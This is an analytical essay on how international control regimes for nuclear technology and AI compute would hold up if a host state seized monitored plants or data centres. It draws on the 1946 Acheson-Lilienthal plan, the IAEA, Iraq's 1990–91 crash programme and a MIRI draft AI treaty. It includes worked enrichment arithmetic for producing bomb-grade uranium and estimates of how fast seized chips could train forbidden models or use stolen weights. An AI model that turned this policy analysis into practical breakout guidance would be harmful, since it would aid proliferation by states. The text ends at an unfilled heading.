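# Enforcing international control of dangerous technology when a host state seizes the installations

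## How the problem arose: international plants on national territory

International control of a dangerous technology means that states hand part of its production or use to a common body, which owns the installations, guards them or monitors what happens inside. Each installation still stands on the territory of a state that has police and an army there, while the common body usually has neither. This problem was already present in the first detailed proposal of this kind, an American plan of March 1946 for an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous atomic plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which set out the plan, conceded that the Authority could not hold its plants by military force against the nation in which they stood. It said that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token".

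The report is popularly named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State whose committee appointed the advisers, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who led them. The five advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), as the document is formally titled, describes how they first looked for a way to make inspection work, then gave up on it because of the technical facts.

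### Why the consultants chose ownership

A peaceful atomic programme and a weapons programme share most of their steps. If nations keep their own mines, reactors and separation plants (which extract uranium-235, the isotope that can be used in a bomb) and promise only not to build weapons, an inspector who finds a working reactor has found no violation. He must work out what the owner means to do with the plutonium, and he faces the same question at every stage from the ore to the finished metal.

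Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion separation plant would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The group doubted that able people would take such jobs, or that an agency with only police duties could keep up with the science well enough to recognise a factory that used a new process. They worried more about rivalry, because a nation that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat first, and inspectors who challenge a government's good faith every day do little to reduce the tension.

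*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority alone should own and run uranium and thorium mines, refineries, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235. It alone would also study atomic explosives. The plan looked feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed few. Anyone else who opened a mine or built a plutonium reactor would break the rules whatever their purpose, since, in the report's words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

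Nations would keep the activities the consultants thought safe: work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power stations that burned fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by mixing in something that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants knew a determined government could remove the denaturant, but they expected this to take large installations and considerable skill. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations written with AI in mind, note that such denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed in it at the time. A government that took over a licensed power reactor would therefore have been closer to a weapon than the plan assumed.

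Barnard and his fellow consultants wrote that no sign of danger could be clearer than interference with an international plant. On that view, a token guard is not a serious weakness, because nobody expects it to hold off the host's troops, and their arrival is itself the warning. The consultants added that placing plants in several countries would keep a seizure from giving one nation an advantage, and that the seizer would need a year or more to make a significant number of weapons.

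Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how other governments respond to a clear warning. If they hesitate mainly because the evidence of cheating is doubtful, international ownership helps a great deal, since the seizure of a plant is hard to misinterpret. If they hesitate because they fear the consequences of acting, they will hesitate over a clear breach too, and the consultants could offer them only time. The consultants wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to act, "alone or in concert", but did not specify what that action should be. Ownership also creates a risk that inspection does not. In 1946 the large production plants, at Hanford and Oak Ridge, were both in the United States. The Authority would have had to build others abroad, some in countries whose governments had previously had no such plants to seize.

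### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position, and on 14 June 1946 Baruch put a tougher version of the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), he kept the international authority but added punishment for listed violations, with no Security Council veto over the penalties. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was in place. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal its secrets before the United States gave up anything. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with the reverse order: a ban on atomic weapons and destruction of existing ones within three months, with supervision to follow, national laws to punish offenders,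 and the veto untouched. In December the Commission approved a report on largely American lines by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on it, and the talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined and judge that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Because the plan was never adopted, it provided no evidence of whether a host government would have respected an Authority plant.

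A much weaker institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took its place in 1957. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, traces the agency to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, in which he offered to share nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. By 1957 prospectors had found that uranium was far more common than the consultants of 1946 believed, and controlling the mines no longer looked workable. So states own their reactors and enrichment plants, and the IAEA checks them through safeguards: accounts of nuclear material, seals, cameras and visits by inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept these checks.

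The IAEA has no troops or power of arrest. Its inspectors enter a plant with the host's permission, and if they find something wrong, the agency reports it to its member governments and the Security Council. This is much like the system the consultants had rejected, international inspection of nationally owned plants. It has not failed as completely as they predicted. Most states still have no nuclear weapons, and diplomats generally give the treaty some of the credit. But Summerscales counts India and Pakistan among the countries that did what the consultants feared, taking peaceful nuclear help and later using it for weapons.

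### Seizure, diversion and withdrawal

A government that wants what a controlled installation can make may seize the installation openly, cheat in secret, or leave the treaty. These acts call for different remedies, and treating them as the same problem leads to mistakes in arguments about enforcement.

Seizure occurs when the host government openly takes over an installation in violation of the rules that govern it. The Authority never owned a reactor, but if it had, the host's soldiers could have occupied the reactor, sent the foreign staff home and kept the plutonium. Where inspectors just monitor a plant, seizure looks less dramatic because the government already controls the building. It needs only to expel the inspectors and break the seals while its obligations still bind it.

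Diversion means secretly removing material or misusing capacity while the controls appear to remain in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty on AI that borrows heavily from nuclear precedent. It cites North Korea, where the IAEA demanded a special inspection after other governments gave it intelligence about plutonium that the country had produced but not declared.

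Withdrawal means leaving a treaty under its own terms. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to build weapons. Governments still dispute whether its notice met the treaty's terms.

Diversion is difficult mainly because it is hard to detect. A seizure is visible almost at once, but other states have to respond before the host state gains anything useful from the plant. Lawful withdrawal may leave the host state in control of the same plant, without a breach that other states can cite. A government can also move from one of these routes to another, as North Korea did, and use the period of secret cheating to reduce the work that remains after it openly breaks with the controls.

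### The AI case: chips and data centres

Those who want international limits on AI have looked for a physical bottleneck like uranium. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, chose the specialised chips used to train large models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these expensive chips working together, while algorithms and ideas cross borders unseen. Few firms can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain.

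The buildings are conspicuous too. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Their draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China lead the coalition and form its initial Executive Council. The draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP beforehand and obtain written approval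 from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to move into a declared facility, or become one, within 120 days. The threshold of 16 is based on how long a run would take on that many chips. With low-precision arithmetic and at half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a small undeclared cluster would need a little over seven days for a run of 10^22 operations, which is in the monitored range, and about two years for a run of 10^24, which is in the forbidden range.

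MIRI's draft agreement follows the IAEA model on ownership, leaving large data centres where they are, in private hands and under continuous monitoring. But it also keeps the best idea of 1946, which was to spare inspectors from having to judge purpose. An undeclared cluster above the limit is a violation whatever it computes, and the parties must presume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors lose that advantage inside a declared data centre, where the same chips can answer customers' questions with an existing model or train a new one. They have to determine which, and the consultants of 1946 thought no inspectorate could solve that problem.

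Scher and colleagues also make an admission similar to the one made in 1946. They write that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent overt ones. Against an open breach, they rely on diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then on whatever other means states have to disrupt the work. They do not propose that an international body own the data centres, so a host government would have no foreign owner to evict.

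### Where the atomic comparison breaks down

The role of chips depends on the current way of building AI, whereas uranium's role depends on physics, and no engineer can start a chain reaction in iron. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4 is 81), and the runs that inspectors only watch under the draft would then matter as much as those it now forbids. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. No comparable trend threatened the 1946 plan, which called for its Authority to do research in order to keep ahead of everyone else.

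Seizing a data centre also leaves other states less time to respond. A government that takes a plutonium reactor still has to extract the plutonium and build weapons from it, whereas one that takes a data centre can train models without any further plant. The MIRI paper acknowledges the objection that letting chips exist at all may leave too little time for others to step in. It answers that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should suffice, but this relies more on hope about governments than on the design itself. A trained model is also harder to recover than plutonium because it is a file, and a government that has copied it elsewhere loses little if it loses the data centre.

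Zaidi and Dafoe stress that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI and have already spread it through the economy. An AI regime would therefore start with data centres that firms built for profit and that host governments can already regulate, tax and search. Concentrating chips at fewer sites makes them easier to monitor and easier for other states to disable, but it also means the host has fewer sites to seize.

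Zaidi and Dafoe add that outsiders can verify nuclear tests and missile deployments without the host's help. A forbidden training run gives no signal like a test explosion. They also argue that a state gains little from more warheads once it is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop giving an advantage. If they are right, a small lead from a seized data centre could be worth more than a small lead from a seized reactor, and other states would be less reassured by holding similar facilities themselves.

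Which state is likely to seize the installations may matter most. The United States and China host most frontier AI development, so they have the most to seize. They are also the two founding members of the Executive Council in the MIRI draft. The Council acts only by consensus, so if either government took over the monitored data centres on its own soil, the Council could not order a response without that government's vote.

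## How long a seized installation takes to become a danger

A government that has just seized an enrichment plant or a data centre still needs time to get its first bomb or forbidden AI system. This is called breakout time. Response time is how long other states need to notice the seizure, agree on what it is and act. If breakout time is longer than response time, other states can still prevent what they fear. Otherwise, they can only punish the host afterwards or live with the result. Most enforcement measures either lengthen breakout time, as armed guards, small stocks and equipment that disables itself do, or shorten response time, as inspection and penalties agreed in advance do.

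The consultants of 1946 had this test in mind when they asked for early danger signals. Sokolski, in his lecture *Early International Nuclear Controls*, interprets this as many months of warning. But the host may have started work before the seizure, for example by finishing a weapon design in secret. The time left therefore depends on how much work remains on the day of the seizure, which outsiders rarely know.

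Breakout time also depends on how many weapons count as a danger. According to Sokolski, American planners in the 1950s worried about a knockout blow with hundreds of bombs or more. In 1957 the American official Harold Stassen accepted that a government might secretly divert enough material for twenty, forty or even fifty bombs, because other nuclear powers would deter it from using them. Sokolski considers this a serious mistake, because scores of bombs could have destroyed the bases of the American bomber force in 1953, and even one could have set off a larger war. Counting only to the first weapon is stricter and gives much shorter breakout times.

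### The year promised in 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that it would take a "year or more" after a seizure to produce weapons "in quantities sufficient to have an important influence on the outcome of war". This estimate depended on the Authority keeping its stocks of bomb material as small as sensible engineering allowed, and denaturing them or holding them at low concentration where it could. The Authority would also have to choose the least dangerous plant designs possible and spread its plants and stocks around the world.

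*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* allows more time for the power reactors that nations could run themselves on denatured fuel. To get bombs from such a reactor, a government would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive fission products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons plants. The report's guess is that making a small number of weapons this way might take two or three years.

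Much of this rested on denaturing, whose technical basis was secret. Time magazine called the consultants' sentence about it the "heart & soul" of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Twelve days after the report was published, the State Department (1946) released a more cautious statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that a denaturant is another isotope of the same element, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove it. A government would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, and would probably take one to three years to build it and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plant already existed, it would take only "some months". The scientists warned against counting on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

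That warning applies to the plan itself, since the Authority would have had its own separation plants. A host that seized both a separation plant and a denatured stockpile would have had the material and the means to reverse the denaturing. The scientists' own estimate for such a host was months. The promised year was more plausible for a country with only a reactor or a store of denatured material on its soil.

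Denaturing turned out differently for the two bomb materials, and for plutonium it failed. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for a long time builds up heavier plutonium isotopes, which make the plutonium harder to use in a weapon. In 1962 the United States nevertheless exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* records that the government declassified this fact in July 1977. The test showed that such a bomb can work, at least for an experienced weapons laboratory. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi still maintains that heavily irradiated plutonium is "effectively demilitarized", because it is unsuitable for weapons of military quality. He may be right about what an army would want, but a government that has seized a reactor and wants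 one bomb quickly has lower standards.

Uranium can be denatured by diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238. International safeguards treat uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as impracticable to turn into a bomb, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) modelled a similar limit for uranium-233 on this rule. Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that denaturing is not technically possible is therefore fair for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium. A government that seizes diluted uranium would have to enrich it again before it could practicably make a bomb, and how long that takes depends on the enrichment capacity it controls.

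### The arithmetic of enrichment

Engineers measure that capacity in separative work units. A unit expresses how much effort it takes to split a quantity of uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste, which they call tails. It is not a unit of energy, and a centrifuge plant uses far less electricity for each one than the older diffusion plants did. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard formula:

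W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln[(1 − x)/x]

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. W measures how much more separated the isotopes are in the two outputs than in the feed. Total uranium and uranium-235 are both conserved, so F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t.

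Such calculations usually take the IAEA's significant quantity as their target. The agency defines this as the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", as quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The amount is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA uses them to set goals for its inspectors.

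At 90 per cent enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.3 per cent, the two balances give about 6,060 kg of feed and 6,035 kg of tails. The formula then gives roughly 49 + 34,830 − 29,520, or about 5,360 units, close to the commonly cited 5,400.

Making the same product from reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent takes only about 1,300 units if the operators discard tails as rich as natural uranium, and nearly 1,700 if they strip the tails down to 0.3 per cent. A government that seized a plant would probably accept the waste, because it would be short of time, not uranium. In either case, most of the work of making bomb material is already complete in ordinary reactor fuel.

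A plant with a capacity of one million units a year delivers about 2,740 a day. In theory, it could produce a significant quantity in two days from natural uranium, or in eleven to fifteen hours from reactor fuel. Using reactor fuel would take at most about 650 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, which the same plant makes in a day and a half of normal operation. The small stocks on which the consultants relied would therefore have to be very small. To ensure a full year of ideal breakout time from natural uranium, a control regime would have to limit the plant to about 5,400 units a year, about 0.5 per cent of its capacity, and keep enriched uranium off the site.

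A plant built for reactor fuel cannot produce uranium enriched to 90 per cent at full efficiency. Its operators would have to rearrange it or run material through it repeatedly, and either would take time and waste capacity. They would then have to convert the product from a gas to metal, and others would have to make the metal into a working weapon. The formula assumes an ideal case and covers none of these steps, so two days is a lower bound on the time needed to produce the material and does not estimate the time needed to build a bomb.

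Some critics think the target itself is too generous. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The time needed when starting from natural uranium would then fall from two days to about six hours. For a plant of this size the change hardly affects enforcement, because governments are unlikely to agree on a response even in two days. It matters more for small plants and small stocks, where an eightfold cut can shorten the time from most of a year to a month.

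### Iraq's crash programme, 1990–91

Iraq shows how long the steps outside the formula can take. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait and a US-led coalition began to gather, the Iraqi government ordered its scientists to make a bomb from its research reactor fuel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the code name as Project 601. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. The consultants of 1946 had wanted small research reactors to run on denatured material, but much of Iraq's fuel was close to bomb grade.

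*Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the quantities from IAEA records. The unused fuel held about 12.6 kg of uranium-235, half a significant quantity. Nearly 11 kg of this was in Soviet fuel enriched to 80 per cent, most of the rest was in Soviet fuel enriched to 36 per cent, and a few hundred grams were in French fuel enriched to 93 per cent. Another 35.6 kg was in fuel that had already been in a reactor, and chemists could not quickly extract the uranium from it.

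Iraq planned to process both kinds of fuel, enrich part of the recovered uranium further in a specially built cascade of 50 centrifuges, and turn the result into metal. NTI puts the expected yield at around 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. According to FAS, if the plan had succeeded, Iraq could have had enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, about sixteen months after the order. The Iraqi scientists did not expect to be able to assemble the device before the end of 1992.

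Other estimates were shorter. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the project aimed to produce a weapon by April 1991, for use against the coalition's forces. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the period that Iraq would need six months to a year once it had the uranium. According to FAS, experts familiar with the inspections thought 6 to 24 months was possible. The April date looks like a political deadline, and the work fell well short of it. By January 1991 the chemists were ready to start recovering uranium from the Soviet fuel, but as late as 1996 the IAEA had found no sign of practical progress on the centrifuge cascade. Iraq also maintained that it had no weapon design beyond preliminary concepts.

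Coalition bombing in January 1991 destroyed the processing equipment at the Tuwaitha research centre and ended the project. The coalition was fighting over Kuwait and did not time the bombing in response to any IAEA alarm about the fuel. After the war the Security Council gave inspectors unusually wide rights in Iraq. According to the IAEA, one of their first aims was to find the reactor fuel, which they feared the Iraqis had hidden. They took control of it, and the last shipment left the country in February 1994, according to Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takats in *Nuclear inspections in Iraq*.

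American and UN officials did not disclose what Iraq had planned to do with the fuel until August 1995. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* attributes the discovery to the inspectors' postwar powers. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* points to the defection that year of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, after which Iraq revealed much more. The two accounts are compatible, since the inspectors were in place to press Iraq when the defection made concealment harder. Outsiders learned of the crash programme more than four years after it had ended and a year and a half after the last of the material had left Iraq.

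The Iraqi case is a better guide to breakout time than to how fast states would react to an open seizure, because Iraq planned a secret diversion. Iraqi scientists expected to need more than two years, mostly for chemical processing, making the metal and developing the weapon, even though the suppliers had already done nearly all the separative work and the formula would suggest that little remained. That is longer than the year promised in 1946, and it would have produced only one bomb. But Iraq had no working enrichment plant and no finished design. A government with both could avoid much of the delay, and it could prepare the design before it touched any safeguarded material.

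### A seized data centre

For AI, the equivalent calculation is the training compute of a forbidden model divided by the speed of the seized chips. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40 per cent utilisation is a reasonable assumption. At that utilisation, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

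At that speed the host takes about seven hours to reach 10^24 operations, the absolute limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A run a hundred times larger takes about a month. The middle row of the table uses Scher and colleagues' estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

| Training compute | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's limit) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 12 days | 28 hours |
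| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days |

These times assume slower chips than the calculation behind the draft's 16-chip limit. That calculation assumed low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed. At that speed, the larger data centre would reach 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^26 in under twelve days.

The host could break the rule in as little as seven hours, which may be long before it has anything dangerous. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the leading models of late 2025 to superintelligence. The IAEA's significant quantity is also a cautious number, but physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires. For AI, no one can yet calculate the breakout time that matters most, which is the time needed to build a dangerous model. Still,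 the host could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. If other governments took six months to respond, it could complete six such runs in a row, each building on what its engineers had learned from the last.

A host that already has a trained model can skip the training. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them is a copy of the model. A data centre that runs models for customers needs the models' weights in some form. If the host can read those weights, or has stolen the weights of a more advanced model, its breakout time is the time it takes to load them onto the chips. The host can also train the model further, starting from where the original developer stopped. An additional 10^25 operations would take the larger data centre about three days.

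Better algorithms shorten the training. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute required. At that rate, the month-long run would take ten days on the same chips after one year, three days after two and one day after three. A government that has openly broken the agreement has no reason to respect its limits on research, but it would have fewer published methods to copy if researchers elsewhere had obeyed those limits.

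Breakout would take longer without experienced staff. Few engineers have run training on 100,000 chips, and if those at the seized site were foreigners who left, the chips might sit idle or lose work to repeated crashes. At 10 per cent utilisation, the one-month run would take almost four months. That estimate also covers only the final run. Developers first collect data, write the training code and test their methods on smaller models, and some large runs fail. A government starting from nothing could spend far longer on this preparation than on the final run.

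Most of the slow work in AI comes before the large training run, and a government that plans its seizure can do that work beforehand, with its own researchers and fewer chips. It could then seize the data centre and come close to the ideal time. The AI case is worse than the nuclear one in this respect, because a trained model needs no further manufacture. Iraq's slowest steps would have come after it had the uranium, so other states would have had time to act even if the fuel had disappeared overnight.

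Shortages of power and spare parts would slow the host less. At about 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s need some 70 megawatts before cooling, but the host controls its own grid and can cut off other users first. An embargo on replacement chips and network equipment would do more harm over years than over weeks, because a data centre can lose a few per cent of its chips and still finish a month-long run. Such shortages would hold back a small country where a foreign company had built and staffed the data centre, but they would hardly slow the United States or China, which have their own engineers, power stations and AI companies.

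## Whether an international agency can defend its installations by force

Breakout time starts when the host gets control of the plant, so a guard that kept the host out for a month would give other states an extra month to respond. The consultants of 1946 did not expect a guard to do this, but they discussed the matter in only a few sentences. A guard can also stop thieves. Even a guard too weak to hold the plant against the host's army may be useful if an attack on it would bring other states into the conflict.

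### What a guard can stop

An agency's guards can manage thieves, who have to get in, find the material and get out again with the host's police after them. The guards only need to delay them until help arrives. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African site that stored bomb-grade uranium, and shot an employee. They got much further than they should have, but left without the uranium.

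Guards at an international agency's installation depend on the host state for much of their power to deter thieves. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, observes that societies restrain criminals by hurting them afterwards, or threatening to, rather than with walls and armed guards. An international agency has no prisons, so it relies on the host's police to catch thieves and the host's courts to jail them. If the host's government seizes the installation, the agency loses that help and has only the guards at the site. Even honest policing gives a data centre limited protection, because a thief can copy a model's weights over a network without coming near the building.

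A host state's army can openly surround the plant, cut off its water and power, close the airspace and wait. Cuba's government has wanted the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay gone since Fidel Castro's revolution, and in 1964 it cut off the base's water supply. The Americans built a desalination plant and stayed. A foreign garrison can outlast a hostile host, but this one has done so because Cuba would lose a war with the United States. The United Nations would have needed a force able to defeat the US Army on its own soil to protect an international plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the same way.

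Forces much weaker than a host state's army have overrun UN troops. In 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other Bosnian towns safe areas. UN planners estimated that deterring attacks on them would take about 34,000 more soldiers, and the Council authorised about 7,600. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army took Srebrenica from a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers in less than a week. A fenced plant is easier to defend than a town, and the Bosnian Serbs were not the host government. Still, governments that would not provide the larger force during a European war would probably not provide one to guard reactors in peacetime.

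An agency has a better chance of holding its installations if the host state is small. A few thousand well-equipped soldiers might hold a plant for weeks against the army of a poor country, especially if they could bring in supplies by sea. That would be little help to a control regime that has to put plants or monitor data centres in the United States, Russia or China.

A guard could also try just to hold the gate for a few hours. That would hardly help foreign governments that need months to respond, but it could give the engineers inside time to wreck the machines before the soldiers reached them, if they had a way to do it.

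Finally, a guard can deter a seizure by serving as what strategists call a tripwire, which *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) defines as a body of troops too small to stop an attack or significantly slow it down. Schelling's example was the Allied garrison in West Berlin, about 12,000 soldiers surrounded by the Red Army. He asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would make it impossible for their governments to stay out of the conflict, and that the Soviet leaders, knowing this, would leave the city alone.

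*The Truth About Tripwires* disputes this reasoning and argues that small deployments do not deter aggression. An attacker may expect to take what it wants before reinforcements arrive, and a government that has lost a few hundred soldiers may decide against losing many thousands more. Berlin held, but the United States had staked its reputation on the city and had nuclear weapons to back its promises, so it is hard to tell how much the garrison contributed.

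A guard at an international plant would make a worse tripwire than the Berlin garrison. If the host killed Irish and Fijian guards, Ireland and Fiji could do little to a great power. The deaths of American guards might have drawn in the United States, but the Soviet government would hardly have let American soldiers guard a plant on its soil for that reason. The host can also seize the plant without killing anyone if its troops surround the guards, take their rifles and drive them to the airport.

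### Plans for an international force

Proposals to arm an international body predate the atomic bomb. In the 1920s and 1930s, many Europeans feared that bombers would destroy their cities in the next war. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) describes the remedy that British and American internationalists favoured. Governments would keep only light aircraft and hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, which would run its own air force and airline. The air force would enforce international law and police arms control. The plan included airliners because many people believed that a factory could quickly turn them into bombers. This made aviation a dual-use technology, and the planners proposed taking the dangerous machines out of national control, much as the consultants of 1946 would propose for reactors. According to Zaidi, they also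 hoped that an international airline would bind countries together through trade.

An air force can strike from outside the host state, but its airfields also stand on some state's territory. Under France's plan at the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference, states could keep heavy bombers if they agreed to put them at the League's disposal in a crisis. The aircraft would then have been on national airfields with national crews when the League asked for them. Bombers can destroy a plant or punish the country around it, but they cannot hold the plant, and either kind of attack is an act of war that governments must first agree on.

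Winston Churchill returned to the idea in March 1946, in his "iron curtain" speech at Fulton, Missouri. He proposed that each country lend the United Nations some air squadrons, which would move from one country to another. Their crews would wear their national uniforms with different badges and "would not be required to act against their own nation". Few governments would have lent squadrons without that exemption, but it meant that a force raised mostly from the great powers would have lost much of its strength whenever one of them was the offender.

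Some people at the time wanted the UN to have atomic bombs as well. Churchill opposed this, and said at Fulton that it would be wrong to entrust the secret to a world organisation still in its infancy. The UN also could not use atomic bombs to guard a reactor, only to threaten the host with enormous destruction. A government that had quietly occupied one factory might well doubt that the UN would destroy a city in reply. And whichever state the bombs were stored in could seize them and have usable weapons immediately.

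The UN Charter contains a weaker form of the interwar plan. Article 45 obliges members to keep air contingents ready for joint enforcement, on terms they would later agree with the Security Council. In 1947 the military representatives of the five permanent members failed to agree on the details. The Americans wanted a force of about 20 divisions and the Soviets about 12. The Soviets also wanted each contingent to stay in its own country until the Council called on it, while the Western governments wanted to be able to station troops elsewhere. As Zaidi notes, no UN air force ever came into being.

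The United States proposed the most ambitious official plan in 1962, at a disarmament conference in Geneva. National armies would shrink in stages until they could only keep order at home, while a UN Peace Force grew. Marshall (1965), in *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, examined this plan and the rival schemes as part of a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to keep the force out of the twelve most populous countries and put its main bases on islands or peninsulas it could easily defend. Sohn suggested Trinidad, Madeira, Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon. A force on Malta would be safe from the Soviet army but would have to invade the Soviet Union to recover a plant seized there. Marshall preferred Schelling's idea of stationing the force inside the large industrial countries.

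### Schelling's argument about strategy

Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers a disarmed world in which an international military authority faces industrial countries that used to have nuclear weapons. Schelling asked what the force would do in a crisis, whereas most plans for such a world concentrated on who would command and pay for it. He warned against expecting an ideal answer, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had not found good strategies for themselves even though they knew whose interests they served.

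He then argued that unless the force is purely ceremonial, it must have a strategy, and its purposes must shape its organisation and doctrine from the start. If a host state moved to seize a plant, the soldiers might defend it, recapture it later, occupy the capital until the government gave in, or bomb the plant. Defending the plant takes infantry who are already there. Occupying a capital takes an invasion army, and bombing takes aircraft and a willingness to spread radioactive material over the surrounding area. A commander who has prepared for one of these options cannot switch to another in the week of the seizure.

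The choice of strategy would therefore become a central issue in world politics, because every government's security would depend on it. A state that expected to be a target would press for a force that could only guard the installations, while its rivals would want one that could invade.

Planning would be awkward even after the members had settled this. Schelling pointed out that political sensitivities kept NATO from acknowledging and preparing for some contingencies, even though it mostly planned against outsiders. An international force would have to plan for fighting each of its own important members, with officers from those countries on the staff. Schelling left the form of command open, but mentioned, as an extreme possibility, that a distrustful political authority might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

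Stationing the force inside the industrial countries removes one of these difficulties, since troops already in a country do not have to invade it. But they depend on that country's roads, ports and electricity, and its army can surround them and hold them hostage.

Schelling's later work gives another reason to expect the host to be less likely to back down. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he argues that everyone believes a country will fight for its homeland, but it has to convince others that it will fight abroad. A government that seizes a plant is acting on its own soil, while the states that want the plant back have to convince that government that they will risk their soldiers for a building in another country.

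### Consent, self-defence and Chapter VII

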